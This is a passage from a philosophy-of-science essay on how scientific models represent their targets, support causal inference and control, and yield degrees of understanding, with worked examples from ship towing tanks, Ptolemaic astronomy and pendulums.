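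Suárez objects to accounts based on denotation because nobody can denote something that doesn't exist. If the client cancels the ship, the model hull in the tank denotes nothing. Nguyen and Frigg reply that it is still a "ship-representation", just as a painting of a dragon is a dragon-picture even though dragons don't exist. This preserves the account, but DEKI's four conditions then apply to a planned ship only once someone builds it. Until then, the engineer's result is about what would happen to any ship built to her plan.

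DEKI has a clear advantage over Suárez's account when an inference fails, because engineers can ask whether they had the wrong ship, the wrong feature or the wrong key. But it explains less well why inferences succeed. Nguyen and Frigg call the key a blank that scientists have to fill in, and accept that philosophers can't fill it in for them. For the ship, the explanation comes from fluid mechanics and many experiments. The two accounts are therefore closer than the dispute suggests, since Suárez's horizontal rules serve much the same purpose as the key, and neither account explains in general why such rules work.

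### Changing the model and changing the target

Manipulation can mean changing the model to see what follows, as when the engineer fits a different bow to the hull and tows it again. It can also mean using what was learned from the model to change the target, as when a shipyard rebuilds the real bow. Knuuttila mainly means the first when she says that people learn from models by manipulating them. Someone who manipulates a model successfully may still fail to change the target as intended.

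A barometer shows why. Suppose that the air pressure is low on 20 days out of every 100, that storms follow on 14 of those days, and that storms also follow on 4 of the other 80. The barometer reads "low" or "fair" without error. A forecaster can model this with a table that gives a 70 percent chance of a storm when the barometer reads "low" and a 5 percent chance when it reads "fair". She can manipulate the table by changing the reading from "low" to "fair" and seeing the risk drop. Her predictions will be as good as the data allow.

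If someone now glues the needle to "fair", there will still be 18 storms in 100 days. The pressure causes both the reading and the storm, and the glue affects only the reading. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{fair}) = 0.05, \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{fair})) = 0.18.$$

The first is the chance of a storm on a day when someone sees the needle at "fair", and the second is the chance when someone moves it there.

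Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, used this kind of case to connect explanation with the effects of changing things. He argued that the barometer reading doesn't explain the storm because moving the needle neither causes nor prevents one. Some ways of moving the needle would not test this fairly. If someone checked the pressure first and set the needle to match, storms would still follow the "low" settings, even though the needle had no effect on them.

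Woodward therefore defined an intervention more strictly than an ordinary action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a later version with four conditions. An intervention on $X$, meant to test whether $X$ affects $Y$, must

1. set the value of $X$ by itself, overriding whatever normally determines it;
2. affect $Y$, if at all, only through $X$;
3. not result from anything that affects $Y$ by another route;
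4. leave the other causes of $Y$ as they were.

The person who sets the needle to match the pressure violates the third condition. A doctor violates the second if her patients recover because they expect the pill to work. Giving them the pill then affects their recovery without the drug having any effect.

Critics object that this definition is circular because it defines causation using the idea of a cause. Woodward accepts that it can't reduce causation to something else, but he replies that an experimenter can check the conditions without knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$. She does need to know other causal facts, such as what moved the needle. His account can therefore be useful, but it implies that people can't draw causal conclusions from a model without already having some causal knowledge.

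More data of the same kind would not always help. The encyclopedia gives two sets of equations that fit exactly the same observations. To make them concrete, let $x$ be the water a plant receives, $y$ the area of its leaves and $z$ the weight of its fruit, with $u$ and $v$ as influences that nobody has measured. One model is

$$y = 2x + u, \qquad z = x + 3y + v.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives another model:

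$$y = 2x + u, \qquad z = 7x + w, \quad \text{where } w = 3u + v.$$

A gardener who only watches her plants will never find an observation that fits one model and not the other. But if she cuts off one unit of leaf area and keeps the watering the same, she will lose three units of fruit if the first model has the causes right, and none if the second does. Tobin's two economies pose a similar problem. Money reaches its turning points before income does in both, but a central bank could use money to control income in only one of them.

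### Prediction, explanation and control

To support prediction, a model has to track the target closely enough for the user's purpose, in the conditions where she will use it. It doesn't have to include any causes. The barometer table meets this standard as long as nobody tampers with the needle. For the ship, the engineer needs an accurate reading and a key that holds for this kind of hull at this speed.

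Explanation requires more. On Woodward's account, a model explains a result if people can use it to answer what-if questions, such as how the result would differ if someone intervened on one of its causes. His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. At a distance $r$, the strength of the field is

$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r},$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge on each meter of wire and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. A physicist can also conclude that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron.

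The relation in the model must therefore be *invariant*, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the things it relates. Woodward's example of a relation that is not invariant is "All the coins in my pocket are dimes". It may be true, but putting a penny in the pocket will not turn the penny into a dime. An invariant relation does not have to be a universal law. Woodward thinks this is why social scientists can explain things although they have few laws, if any.

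An intervention doesn't have to be one that anyone can carry out. The moon's gravity explains the tides, although nobody can move the moon. Such cases are harder for Peter Menzies and Huw Price, who defined causes by what a free agent could bring about. They argued that we can say friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake because seismologists can produce similar effects in artificial simulations. The encyclopedia objects that a small model may leave out processes that become important at full size, so the simulation has to share the causes of the real earthquake, not just resemble it superficially. The same problem arises with the towed hull, which engineers can use only because they know roughly how friction changes with size.

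To control a target, people need an invariant relation that involves something they can change. The relation also has to hold in the target's circumstances and for a change of the size they intend. Suppose the engineer adds a bulb to the model's bow, below the waterline, and the reading falls by 1.5 newtons with almost no change in friction. Using the key, she can predict that a bulb of the same shape, 25 times as large, will reduce the ship's resistance by about 23,400 newtons. She doesn't need to know how the bulb changes the waves, although on Woodward's account she already has the beginnings of an explanation.

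Suppose she sands the model's hull instead, and the reading falls by the same 1.5 newtons. She can't multiply this by 15,625, because the saving comes from friction. She can't even assume that the same finish will be smooth enough for the ship. A thin layer of water close to the hull hides small bumps, and this layer is thinner on the faster ship, so a roughness that made no difference in the tank can slow the ship down. So she can use the model to decide how to shape the bow but not how to finish the hull.

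Control is harder still if the target can respond to the change. When a user of the Phillips machine turns the tax valve, consumption falls, and the pipes behave the same way every time. A government that raises taxes may also change how households plan, for instance by leading them to expect a tax cut after the next election. They might then spend their savings, and consumption would fall by less than the machine's users expected. To use the machine for setting taxes, economists would need evidence from outside the machine that the relation between income and spending would stay the same under the new policy.

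## Whether a tool must also represent its target

Naval engineers have predicted the resistance of ships from towed hulls since the 1870s, and their predictions are usually good enough to choose an engine by. Defenders of representation think the tool account cannot explain this success on its own. Their argument resembles one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in the 1970s for believing scientific theories, whose success he thought would otherwise be a miracle. For models, it runs as follows:

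1. Inferences from models succeed too often for luck.
2. Only some match between models and their targets could explain this.
3. If people learn about a target because a model matches it, they learn because the model represents it.
4. So anyone who explains learning from models by calling them tools relies on representation after all.

### Success and luck

People hear more about the models that worked than about the ones that failed. Suppose 1,024 economists each build a model that does no better than a coin toss at predicting whether growth will speed up or slow down next year. After ten years, on average one model will have a perfect record, and textbooks will describe that one. In 1980 Bas van Fraassen similarly explained the success of scientific theories by pointing out that scientists abandon the ones that fail.

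Selection of this kind explains why scientists have successful models, but not why a particular model keeps succeeding. The lucky economist's model has an even chance of being wrong in the eleventh year, whereas engineers still get usable predictions for hulls nobody has towed before. So the first premise holds for the towing tank, but it is much less secure for Tobin's economies or Schelling's checkers, which have no comparable record of predictions that could have failed.

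Zamora Bonilla, in *Models, representation, and idealization* (2025), goes further and denies that we learn about the world from models at all. He thinks we learn from observation which models work. A student can learn chemistry from the periodic table only because generations of chemists tested the hypotheses behind it. He grants that a model can suggest connections nobody would otherwise have thought of, but he counts these as conjectures until someone tests them. In his view, scientists establish the success of each model separately, so that success can't support a general conclusion about models.

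### What has to match

On one reading, the second premise is almost trivial. If a scientist draws true conclusions about a target from a model, then the model, suitably translated, matches the target at least in those conclusions. To explain her success, the match would have to go deeper. Ptolemy's astronomy had such a match, but not in the causes or the arrangement of the parts, where one would naturally look for it.

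Suppose, for simplicity, that the earth and Mars circle the sun at steady speeds, at distances $a$ and $b$ and with angular speeds $\alpha$ and $\beta$. At time $t$, the position of Mars relative to the earth is

$$(b\cos\beta t - a\cos\alpha t,\;\; b\sin\beta t - a\sin\alpha t).$$

Ptolemy kept the earth at rest. In his model, Mars moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose center moves around the earth on a larger circle. If the small circle has radius $a$, the large one has radius $b$, and Mars starts in the right place, exactly the same formula gives its position relative to the earth. An astronomer who wants to know where to look for Mars will get the same answer from both models. (Real orbits are not perfect circles, and Ptolemy added further devices to cope with the differences.)

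Ptolemy could observe only the direction of Mars, so he could work out the ratio of the two radii but not their sizes. He put it at 39.5 to 60, or about 0.658. The modern ratio of the earth's distance from the sun to Mars's distance is about 0.656. His model succeeded because its small circle matched the earth's orbit, though he didn't know this. This supports the second premise, but it also means a long run of good predictions is weak evidence that a model has the arrangement right.

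The third premise moves from matching to representing. Two copies of the same newspaper match almost perfectly, and a reader can learn what is on page 5 of her neighbor's copy by reading her own, yet neither copy represents the other. A pragmatist could answer that her copy becomes a representation once she uses it this way. But her conclusion is true because the copies match, and they match because of how they were printed, whether or not she uses one to learn about the other. A defender of the tool account can therefore accept that success requires a match without accepting that representation explains the success.

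### Building knowledge in

Knuuttila's reply instead concerns how scientists can know whether to believe a model's conclusion. A match between the model and its target may explain why the conclusion is true, but Ptolemy had no way of comparing his small circle with the earth's orbit. Knuuttila uses "distributed justification" for the support that a model gets from its ingredients and from later triangulation.

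The economist and philosopher Uskali Mäki distinguishes models studied to learn about the world from "freely floating" ones studied for their own sake. Knuuttila doubts that models divide so neatly in practice, because the questions and knowledge that go into a model already connect it to the world. The value of this connection depends on what went into the model, as one of Boumans's cases illustrates.

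In 1935 the Polish economist Michał Kalecki published a model of the business cycle. He assumed that firms order more equipment when investment is high, order less when they already own a lot, and receive it only after a delay. Let $J$ be the orders beyond what firms need to replace worn-out equipment, and let $\theta$ be the delay. The model then comes down to

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \frac{m}{\theta}\,\bigl[J(t) - J(t-\theta)\bigr] - n\,J(t-\theta),$$

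where $m$ is how strongly orders respond to current investment and $n$ is how strongly existing equipment discourages them. German figures on construction and machinery suggested a delay of about 0.6 years. Kalecki also required the swings to stay the same size forever, because real business cycles seemed neither to die out nor to explode. With $m = 0.95$ and $n = 0.121$, the cycle lasts about ten years, and economists at the time put real cycles at eight to twelve.

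The delay has some support because it came from measurements, but the requirement of steady swings has none. If $m$ is 0.90 instead of 0.95, each swing is less than half the size of the one before, so the cycles persist only because Kalecki required them to. He calculated the length of the cycle rather than assuming it, so its agreement with experience gives the model some support. Built-in justification therefore supports some parts of a model more than others, and anyone who wants to rely on the model has to ask whether its makers had evidence for each ingredient or chose it to get the result.

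A defender of representation will reply that the good ingredients are simply accurate information about the target. The figure of 0.6 years represents an actual delay in German industry. If it had been badly wrong, the rest of Kalecki's procedure could have made up for it only by luck. The same applies to the later checks, since an experiment helps only if it reveals something true about the world. On this view, Knuuttila has split accurate representation into parts and renamed it.

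The reply is right that someone who learns about a target from a model needs accurate information about it from somewhere. But the accuracy of the pieces doesn't determine whether the whole model is accurate. Ptolemy put a very good ratio into the wrong arrangement of planets, and Carnot reached a correct limit partly from a false theory of heat. Scientists also usually have evidence for the pieces long before they have evidence for the whole. Knuuttila can therefore accept that accurate information goes into a model and still deny that scientists trust the model because they have first established that it matches its target. The reply would refute the view that accuracy plays no part, but she has never held that view.

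### The same evidence, described differently

In his 2026 reply to the tool account, Sartori describes the evidence in nearly the same way. He distinguishes internal correctness, whether someone has read the model properly, from external correctness, whether their conclusion about the target is true. A person can read a treasure map perfectly and find no treasure. If nobody can inspect the target directly, he writes, scientists have to look outside the model, to confirmed theories and the results of other models, which is very close to Knuuttila's triangulation.

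The remaining disagreement is about whether the concept of representation can explain anything. Sanches de Oliveira argues that it can't. Philosophers have to allow that some models misrepresent their targets, or they could never call a model wrong. But if Ptolemy's model and a modern one both represent the solar system, representing it can't be why one is more successful.

Sartori answers that models lead to true conclusions because they represent their targets accurately. People decide what a model represents, but they don't decide whether it is accurate. Someone can declare that a pencil is a model of the universe, and it will still be a bad one. This meets the objection, but it makes the second premise true by definition, so the premise explains nothing. Sartori defines a model as accurate when the target has the properties that users attribute to it on the basis of the model. Saying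 that their conclusions are true because the model is accurate then only means that they are true because the target is as they describe it. An explanation needs something more specific, such as the physics of waves for a towed hull or the earth's orbit for Ptolemy's small circle.

Sartori concedes that no universal answer exists, because any inference from a model to the world goes beyond what the model alone can guarantee. He still thinks DEKI helps organize the search for an explanation in a particular case. By comparison, he finds the claim that people build models to answer questions "terribly general". That is fair of the claim by itself, but Knuuttila's account of notations and materials is much more specific.

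Despite his defense, he rejects Frigg and Nguyen's earlier claim that philosophers must understand how models represent in order to understand how people learn from them. His exceptions include design models and models for practicing experimental techniques. But he counts the water flea *Daphnia* as a representation when biologists use it to detect poisons in a lake, because they translate its condition into a level of toxicity. Others regard this as simply detection. If a sick flea represents a lake, representation is so common that it can hardly be what distinguishes learning from models.

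### Dropping representation altogether

Sanches de Oliveira wants the tool account to do without the concept of representation. In 2022 he separated three claims that defenders of representation tend to treat as one: that models are representations, that people learn from them because they represent, and that philosophers should therefore analyze models in the terms they use for representations. Someone can consistently hold that models are tools and accept some or all of these claims, a position he calls *hybrid artifactualism*. His own *radical artifactualism* treats models as tools and rejects all three.

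Sanches de Oliveira places every earlier version of the tool view in the hybrid group. Morgan and Morrison said explicitly that people learn from models through representation, and he includes Knuuttila and Currie because they keep representational terms. He thinks Currie's distinction between vehicle and content suits words, since "water" on paper and "water" in speech are two vehicles for one content, but nobody asks what the content of a hammer is. He aims to show that philosophers have another option, perhaps a more fruitful one, without claiming that the hybrid view is inconsistent.

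Sanches de Oliveira takes one of his reasons from the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris, who warns against interpreting ancient objects as if they were words. A vase gets its significance from what people do with it, not from referring to something, as the word "vase" does. Sanches de Oliveira thinks philosophers make the same mistake with models. He also points out that one laboratory rat can serve in studies of blood pressure, learning and drug safety, and he finds it odd to ask whether the rat represents all its past and future uses.

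Scientists themselves routinely say that their models represent things. Sanches de Oliveira replies that people often explain their own practice poorly. Soccer players can talk at length about free kicks without being able to explain how they strike the ball. In experiments by Lars Hall and Petter Johansson, people gave reasons for choices they had not made. Sanches de Oliveira concludes only that the way scientists talk may lead philosophers to focus on the wrong thing, not that scientists are mistaken.

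Zamora Bonilla finds this project unintelligible. He compares it to describing the work of instrument makers and musicians without musical vocabulary, and treating the musicians' own use of that vocabulary as a philosophical error. He overstates his opponent's position when he sums it up as the view that nothing is a model of anything, but his comparison still has force. Instrument makers use musical terms during their work as well as when they describe it afterward. They listen for a particular note while they adjust a string. Naval engineers similarly shape a model hull from the plans of a particular ship, and would discard it if they found they had used the wrong plans. The soccer players and the people in the experiments were explaining what they had already done, so they are a poor comparison for talk that guides the work.

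Zamora Bonilla defends a middle position. He calls models "inferential prostheses", artifacts that help people draw conclusions they could not easily reach unaided. In his view, a model represents a target simply because people use it in this way, and they infer its accuracy from its success.

### Similar actions

Sanches de Oliveira proposes replacing representation with *action-relevant similarity*. A butter knife can turn a screw because it resembles a screwdriver in the ways that matter for that action. Someone can learn about using one by handling the other, although neither represents the other. On this proposal, a model is useful when what people can do with it resembles what they could do to another system. They acquire skills and expectations by working with the model and can then bring these to the other system. He thinks the extent of the similarity is an empirical matter.

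One of his examples is an equation that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. People who wag both index fingers slowly can move them either symmetrically or in alternation. As they speed up, the alternating movement suddenly gives way to the symmetrical one. If $\phi$ is the difference in phase between the fingers, then

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi.$$

In alternating movement, $\phi = \pi$. A small disturbance $\varepsilon$ changes at the rate $(a - 4b)\,\varepsilon$, so it dies away only if $b/a$ is greater than 1/4. Faster movement corresponds to a smaller $b/a$, and the alternation breaks down below 1/4. Researchers later applied the equation to coordination between two people. On the radical view, they discovered a new use for a tool, much as someone discovers that a butter knife can turn screws, and nobody has to decide whether the equation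 already represented pairs of people in 1985.

This is a good description of how models spread, and it shows where Sanches de Oliveira disagrees with the argument from success. He accepts that a match explains success but denies that a match amounts to representation.

The butter knife example does not carry over well to equations, however. Turning a knife resembles turning a screwdriver, but writing a smaller number for $b/a$ does not resemble asking two people to swing their legs faster. The two actions correspond only because researchers read $\phi$ as a difference in phase and $b/a$ as an indication of pace. Without that reading, the equation is no more similar to a pair of people than to anything else. Knuuttila can account for this correspondence with internal representation, but the radical version gives that up. The Phillips machine raises the same problem, since opening a valve resembles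 cutting taxes only for someone who knows what the pipes stand for.

Sartori raises a related difficulty about transferring skills. Someone who has practiced hammering on tables can move on to chairs without a theory of either. But a biologist who has learned to alter genes in fruit flies and wants to do the same in mice has to assume the two animals are alike in the relevant respects. The more a technique depends on theory, the more its user relies on claims about what both systems are like.

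### When a tool misleads

A misleading model can work smoothly for centuries, whereas someone turning a screw with a butter knife notices at once when it slips. In Ptolemy's model, for example, Venus is always closer to the earth than the sun is and in roughly the same direction as the sun, so from the earth it should never look more than a crescent. In 1610 Galileo saw it through a telescope with its disk almost fully lit.

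Sanches de Oliveira can say that astronomers acquired expectations from the model, and that these expectations failed when they looked through a telescope. But the model was misleading about Venus before telescopes existed, when no action had yet failed, and it would have been misleading if nobody had ever built one. He could answer that the astronomers' beliefs about Venus were false and that the model was merely the tool that led to them. This answer is consistent, and it confines representation to what people think and say. He would then have to explain why competent astronomers formed those beliefs from the diagram, and the obvious explanation is that they took one of its circles to be the path of Venus.

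Sanches de Oliveira also needs to distinguish a bad model from a bad user. Someone who misreads a good treasure map and someone who correctly reads a false one both dig and find nothing. He could appeal to skill, since a trained reader would have dug elsewhere in the first case but in the same place in the second. This shows whether the map or the reader was at fault, but only by relying on what the map indicates to people who know how to read it.

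Other philosophers have run into similar trouble trying to do without reference. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord count a model as a representation of a target if it gives scientifically justified answers to questions about that target. Sartori, in *Smugglers of reference*, objects that an inference from a model can't be correct or incorrect until someone has specified which target it concerns. A towed hull may be an excellent guide to one ship but a dangerous one to another, so an engineer has to know which ship her client is building. Sanches de Oliveira could say that the engineer aims the tool at a ship as a carpenter aims a hammer at a nail. But the engineer can be wrong about a ship on the other side of the world, without the physical contact that hammering a nail requires.

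### What each side can explain

Defenders of representation can explain how a model can be wrong about Venus even if nobody checks it, but merely calling a model accurate doesn't explain why it succeeds. Either accuracy just means that the model's conclusions are true, or it is something like Ptolemy's ratio, which nobody at the time could have cited as a reason to trust his model.

Knuuttila can explain how people reasonably come to trust a model before they know whether it matches its target, and why they need other models and experiments to do so. But she must appeal to accurate information to explain why trusting the model works, though she can leave open whether the model as a whole is accurate.

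Sanches de Oliveira can explain how a single rat or equation comes to serve purposes nobody had in mind at first, and how people acquire skills by handling it. His account works best for physical tools that people use on things within reach, and least well for marks on paper that give a reader a false belief about a distant planet, because the marks do this only when the reader takes them to stand for something.

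## How using a model yields degrees of understanding

People who learn to handle a model often say they have come to understand its target. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, notes that the first philosophers of scientific explanation treated understanding as a by-product of having an explanation and left it to psychologists. Many philosophers now regard understanding as an ability, or as partly made up of abilities. This suits the tool view, because people acquire abilities by using tools. It also helps explain why understanding comes in degrees, since one person can often do more with a model than another.

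### Three people and a pendulum

Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara want to know the period of a pendulum, which is the time it takes to swing out and back. Ana has timed small swings at four lengths:

| Length (meters) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period (seconds) | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.01 | 2.84 |

Ben has never timed a pendulum, but he has a formula,

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}},$$

where $T$ is the period, $L$ is the length and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 meters per second squared on earth.

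Clara has the formula and can also derive it. When a weight of mass $m$ hangs at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its path with a force of $mg\sin\theta$. By Newton's second law,

$$mL\ddot{\theta} = -mg\sin\theta.$$

The mass cancels, so a heavier weight makes no difference. If the angle is small and Clara measures it in radians, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$. The equation then has the solution $\theta = \theta_0\cos(\sqrt{g/L}\;t)$, where $\theta_0$ is the angle at which she lets go. A cosine repeats every $2\pi$, which gives Ben's formula.

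Clara can also see from the derivation where the formula fails. An angle of 60 degrees is 1.047 radians, but its sine is 0.866. Using the angle in place of the sine overstates gravity's pull by about 21 percent at the top of the swing, so a real pendulum takes longer to swing than the formula implies. For a better estimate, she multiplies the formula by $1 + \theta_0^2/16$.

All three then answer the same four questions, in seconds:

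| | Ana | Ben | Clara | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 meters long | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 9 meters long | 8.65 | 6.02 | 6.02 | 6.02 |
| 1 meter long, on the Moon | no answer | 4.94 | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| 1 meter long, released at 60 degrees | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.14 | 2.15 |

Ana draws straight lines between her measurements and extends the last line beyond them. This makes her answer less than 2 percent too short between two of her lengths, but 44 percent too long at 9 meters. She can't say anything about the Moon, because gravity doesn't appear in her table. Ben can put the Moon's gravity (1.62) into his formula, provided he knows that $g$ stands for gravity and isn't just a number to copy. For the wide swing, the correct period is about 7 percent longer than his answer, and he can't discover this from the formula.

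### Knowing, predicting and feeling sure

Ana could add a thousand lengths to her table and still be unable to answer the question about the Moon. Perhaps she needs facts of another kind, or a better grasp of how her facts fit together. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) describe a similar view held by the philosopher Christoph Kelp, who thinks that someone understands a phenomenon as well as possible if she knows everything about it and how all of it is connected.

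Kelp accepts an odd consequence of his view, that an omniscient being would have perfect understanding even if it could not draw a single inference. In *MUDdy understanding*, Wilkenfeld (2015) disagrees, using a termite example from earlier work with Hellmann. Each termite walks at random until it meets a wood chip. If it is already carrying a chip, it drops that chip there. Otherwise, it picks up the one it has found. It then walks on. These rules are enough for the termites to clear a landscape of scattered chips. Wilkenfeld argues that a researcher could know both the rules and the result but not see how one leads to the other until she watches a simulation.

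Termites drop chips only beside other chips, so they use up old piles but never start new ones. Someone who knows this can see why the ground clears without running a simulation, which makes the example less decisive than it looks. But she still has to put the facts together, which Kelp's omniscient being could not do, and running a simulation is a good way to find out which fact to look for.

The ability to predict is a better test of understanding than the ability to list facts. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Petri Ylikoski suggests that, other things being equal, people understand a phenomenon better if they can predict it more precisely and in a broader range of circumstances. By this measure, Clara understands pendulums better than Ben does, and Ben better than Ana. But Ylikoski does not equate understanding with prediction, because scientists must also be able to explain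 what they understand to others. Someone can also predict well by luck while understanding very little, like Wilkenfeld's imagined diviners, who examine animals' livers and always say correctly where Venus will appear, although the livers have nothing to do with it.

A feeling of understanding is an even worse guide. *Understanding Physics* (2021) reports J. D. Trout's argument that scientists have often felt they understood something when their explanation was wrong. The feeling is therefore not sufficient for understanding, and Trout held that it isn't necessary either. In experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. They lowered their ratings after trying to use that understanding to write out how the devices worked.

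### Understanding as something people can do

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that scientists need theories they can use with some fluency. They call a theory *intelligible* to a group of scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Clara can say that a wide swing will take longer than a narrow one without first calculating the difference. Ben can see from his formula that a pendulum four times as long will take twice as long to swing, but he can't foresee anything about wide swings. Intelligibility therefore depends on the user as well as the theory. De Regt has argued from the history of physics that some scientists reason best with pictures and others with mechanisms or abstract principles.

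De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. He treats intelligibility, or how easy a theory is to use, as more important than truth. His 2017 book also requires an explanation based on an intelligible theory to be internally consistent and to agree with observation, though scientists may weigh these two values differently from case to case.

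According to a review of the book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, these standards may let in "just-so stories", which people invent to fit facts they already have. The review also questions de Regt's claim that the length of a shadow can, in some contexts, explain the height of the flagpole that casts it. The pendulum raises the same problem, because being able to calculate one quantity from another is not enough to explain it. Ben can calculate from a period of two seconds that a pendulum is 99 centimeters long, but the period doesn't normally explain the length. Even when a clockmaker cuts the rod to get that period, her goal and how she achieved it explain the length, so I think the example gives de Regt less support than it seems to.

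Alison Hills gives a more detailed list of abilities. She thinks someone who understands why something happens has "cognitive control" over the connection between the reason and the result. Such a person can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, work out the result from the reason, and do the same for similar cases. For example, Clara should be able to explain why a child who stands up on a playground swing goes back and forth faster. Standing up raises the child's center of mass, which has much the same effect as shortening a pendulum. A student who has only memorized Clara's derivation might be unable to explain this.

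Kareem Khalifa, who defends a rival view, replies that these abilities add nothing new, because someone who really knows a correct explanation already has the reasoning skills that matter, and any further skill is trivial or unnecessary. On his view, a person who works through a model is just acquiring more explanatory knowledge. Wilkenfeld answers that even if understanding is possible without further skills, having them could still improve it. This seems right about the student, who knows a correct explanation in an ordinary sense of "know". If Khalifa says that the student doesn't really know it because he can't apply it to the swing, then Khalifa has included Hills's abilities in his definition of knowledge.

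Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) connects these abilities to models more directly. On this account, someone understands a thing if she has a mental representation of it that she could change in small ways to draw useful conclusions about the thing or to act on it. The context determines which conclusions and actions count as useful. Ben can adapt his representation to the Moon by replacing 9.81 with 1.62. Ana can change the numbers in her table too, but she doesn't know how to change them for the Moon.

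Wilkenfeld requires only mental manipulation, but most people would need paper to work out how long a wide swing takes. In *External representations and scientific understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015) treat modeling as extended cognition, which means that part of the thinking takes place in things outside the head, such as diagrams, equations and computers. They combine this with a view of explanation close to Woodward's, so a model adds to its users' understanding by extending the range of what-if questions they can answer. This fits Knuuttila's observation that people need something concrete to work on, and it adds a way to say how much people learn from that work, which her account otherwise lacks.

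### When neither person understands better

Clara gives every correct answer that Ben gives and improves on one that he gets wrong, so they are easy to rank. Ana and Ben would be harder to rank if Ana had also timed a one-meter pendulum released at 60 degrees, because each would then have a correct answer that the other lacked. Ana would have the correct answer of 2.15 seconds for the wide swing, which Ben gets wrong, and Ben would still have the correct answer for the Moon, for which Ana has none.

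The comparison becomes more complicated when it includes how accurately and easily people answer questions, as well as the range of questions they can answer. Suppose Dev repairs clocks and knows from experience how far to turn the nut under a pendulum when a clock loses a minute a day. Clara can work out that the pendulum has to be about 1.4 millimeters shorter, because a small percentage change in length changes the period by half that percentage. Dev will finish the job before Clara finishes her calculation, but he can't explain why the adjustment works and wouldn't know how to adjust the clock on the Moon, where gravity is weaker.

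People's understanding also differs in depth, meaning how far they can explain the regularities they rely on. Ben takes his formula for granted, whereas Clara explains it with Newton's laws. She in turn takes for granted that the mass that resists acceleration is the same as the mass that gravity pulls on. Einstein made this equality a starting point of general relativity. Hubert and Malfatti add that people understand something more deeply if they know what it is made of as well as why it behaves as it does. They criticize de Regt for not counting this as deeper understanding.

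One person clearly understands a phenomenon better than another if she does at least as well in range, accuracy, depth and ease, and better in at least one of them. By this standard, Clara understands better than Ben. In other cases, who understands better depends on how much weight each dimension has. Wilkenfeld, who considers only how accurate people's representations are and what they can do with them, thinks the context should set the weights. An engineer building a bridge mostly needs to be able to use her representations, while someone writing a physics textbook mostly needs accurate ones. Wilkenfeld adds that inaccuracy is still a defect in the engineer's understanding, even if nobody building the bridge cares about it.

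This makes it difficult to measure understanding with a single score. De Regt and his colleagues have begun to explore a benchmark for degrees of understanding that would apply to both humans and machines, according to the Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 225 Henk De Regt*. If their benchmark produces one number, they will have to decide how to weigh slow, deep answers against quick adjustments to a clock.

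A trade-off between accuracy and ease also complicates the idea of ideal understanding. Khalifa says that someone understands a thing ideally if nobody could possibly understand it better. If gaining accuracy always means losing some ease, two people could both be ideal in this sense without understanding the thing equally well, because neither could improve in one respect without getting worse in the other.

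### Must understanding rest on truths?

Clara's derivation falsely assumes that the string is weightless, that there is no air and that the pendulum's weight is a single point. Ana's table contains only measurements, so if understanding had to come from true statements alone, Ana would have a better claim to it than Clara.

In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that scientists often understand things because their models are false. One of her examples is a drop of water forming at a faucet. Just before the drop breaks off, the neck of water is so much longer than it is wide that physicists can treat it as a line. They can also ignore gravity. With these simplifications, they can solve the equations and explain why different liquids break off in the same shape. Elgin argues that a complete description of every drop, even if we could produce one, would hide this similarity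 because it would include all the details in which the drops differ.

She makes a similar point about biologists who treat a population as infinitely large. Suppose half the copies of a gene are of type A, and natural selection slightly favors A, raising its share by 0.5 percentage points per generation. In a population of 50 animals with two copies each, chance alone typically moves the share by about 5 points either way, which hides the effect of selection in a single generation. In an infinite population, chance has no effect on the share. No such population exists, but the model isolates the effect of selection, which is also present in the real one.

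Michael Strevens has a more cautious explanation of why such falsehoods are acceptable. In his view, they concern only things that make no difference to the result, such as the exact shape of gas molecules when a physicist explains how pressure depends on volume. Khalifa also allows some inaccuracy, but he thinks even minimal understanding requires an approximately true explanation, meaning that at least some of the factors it cites actually make a difference.

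Elgin and Khalifa disagree less about Clara than it might seem. Length and gravity do make a difference to the period, so she meets Khalifa's condition even though the string in her model is weightless. Hubert and Malfatti suggest why by distinguishing the accuracy of a model from the accuracy of what people believe on the basis of it. Clara knows that real strings have weight, and what she concludes about real pendulums is nearly true. Similarly, a physicist who ignores gravity in a drop learns that gravity hardly matters at that moment. Elgin is right that the physicist needed a false model to learn this truth, but that doesn't show that false beliefs are part of understanding.

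The disagreement concerns people who believe their false models. De Regt and Victor Gijsbers argued in 2017 that people can gain understanding from wildly false theories. One of their examples is the phlogiston theory, on which burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, whereas chemists now say that burning things combine with oxygen. Hubert and Malfatti reply that a modern chemist can still extract a truth from the old theory, because a burning substance does give up some of its hold on its electrons. But extracting that truth requires knowing modern chemistry, so their reply doesn't show that eighteenth-century chemists, who knew nothing of electrons, understood combustion.

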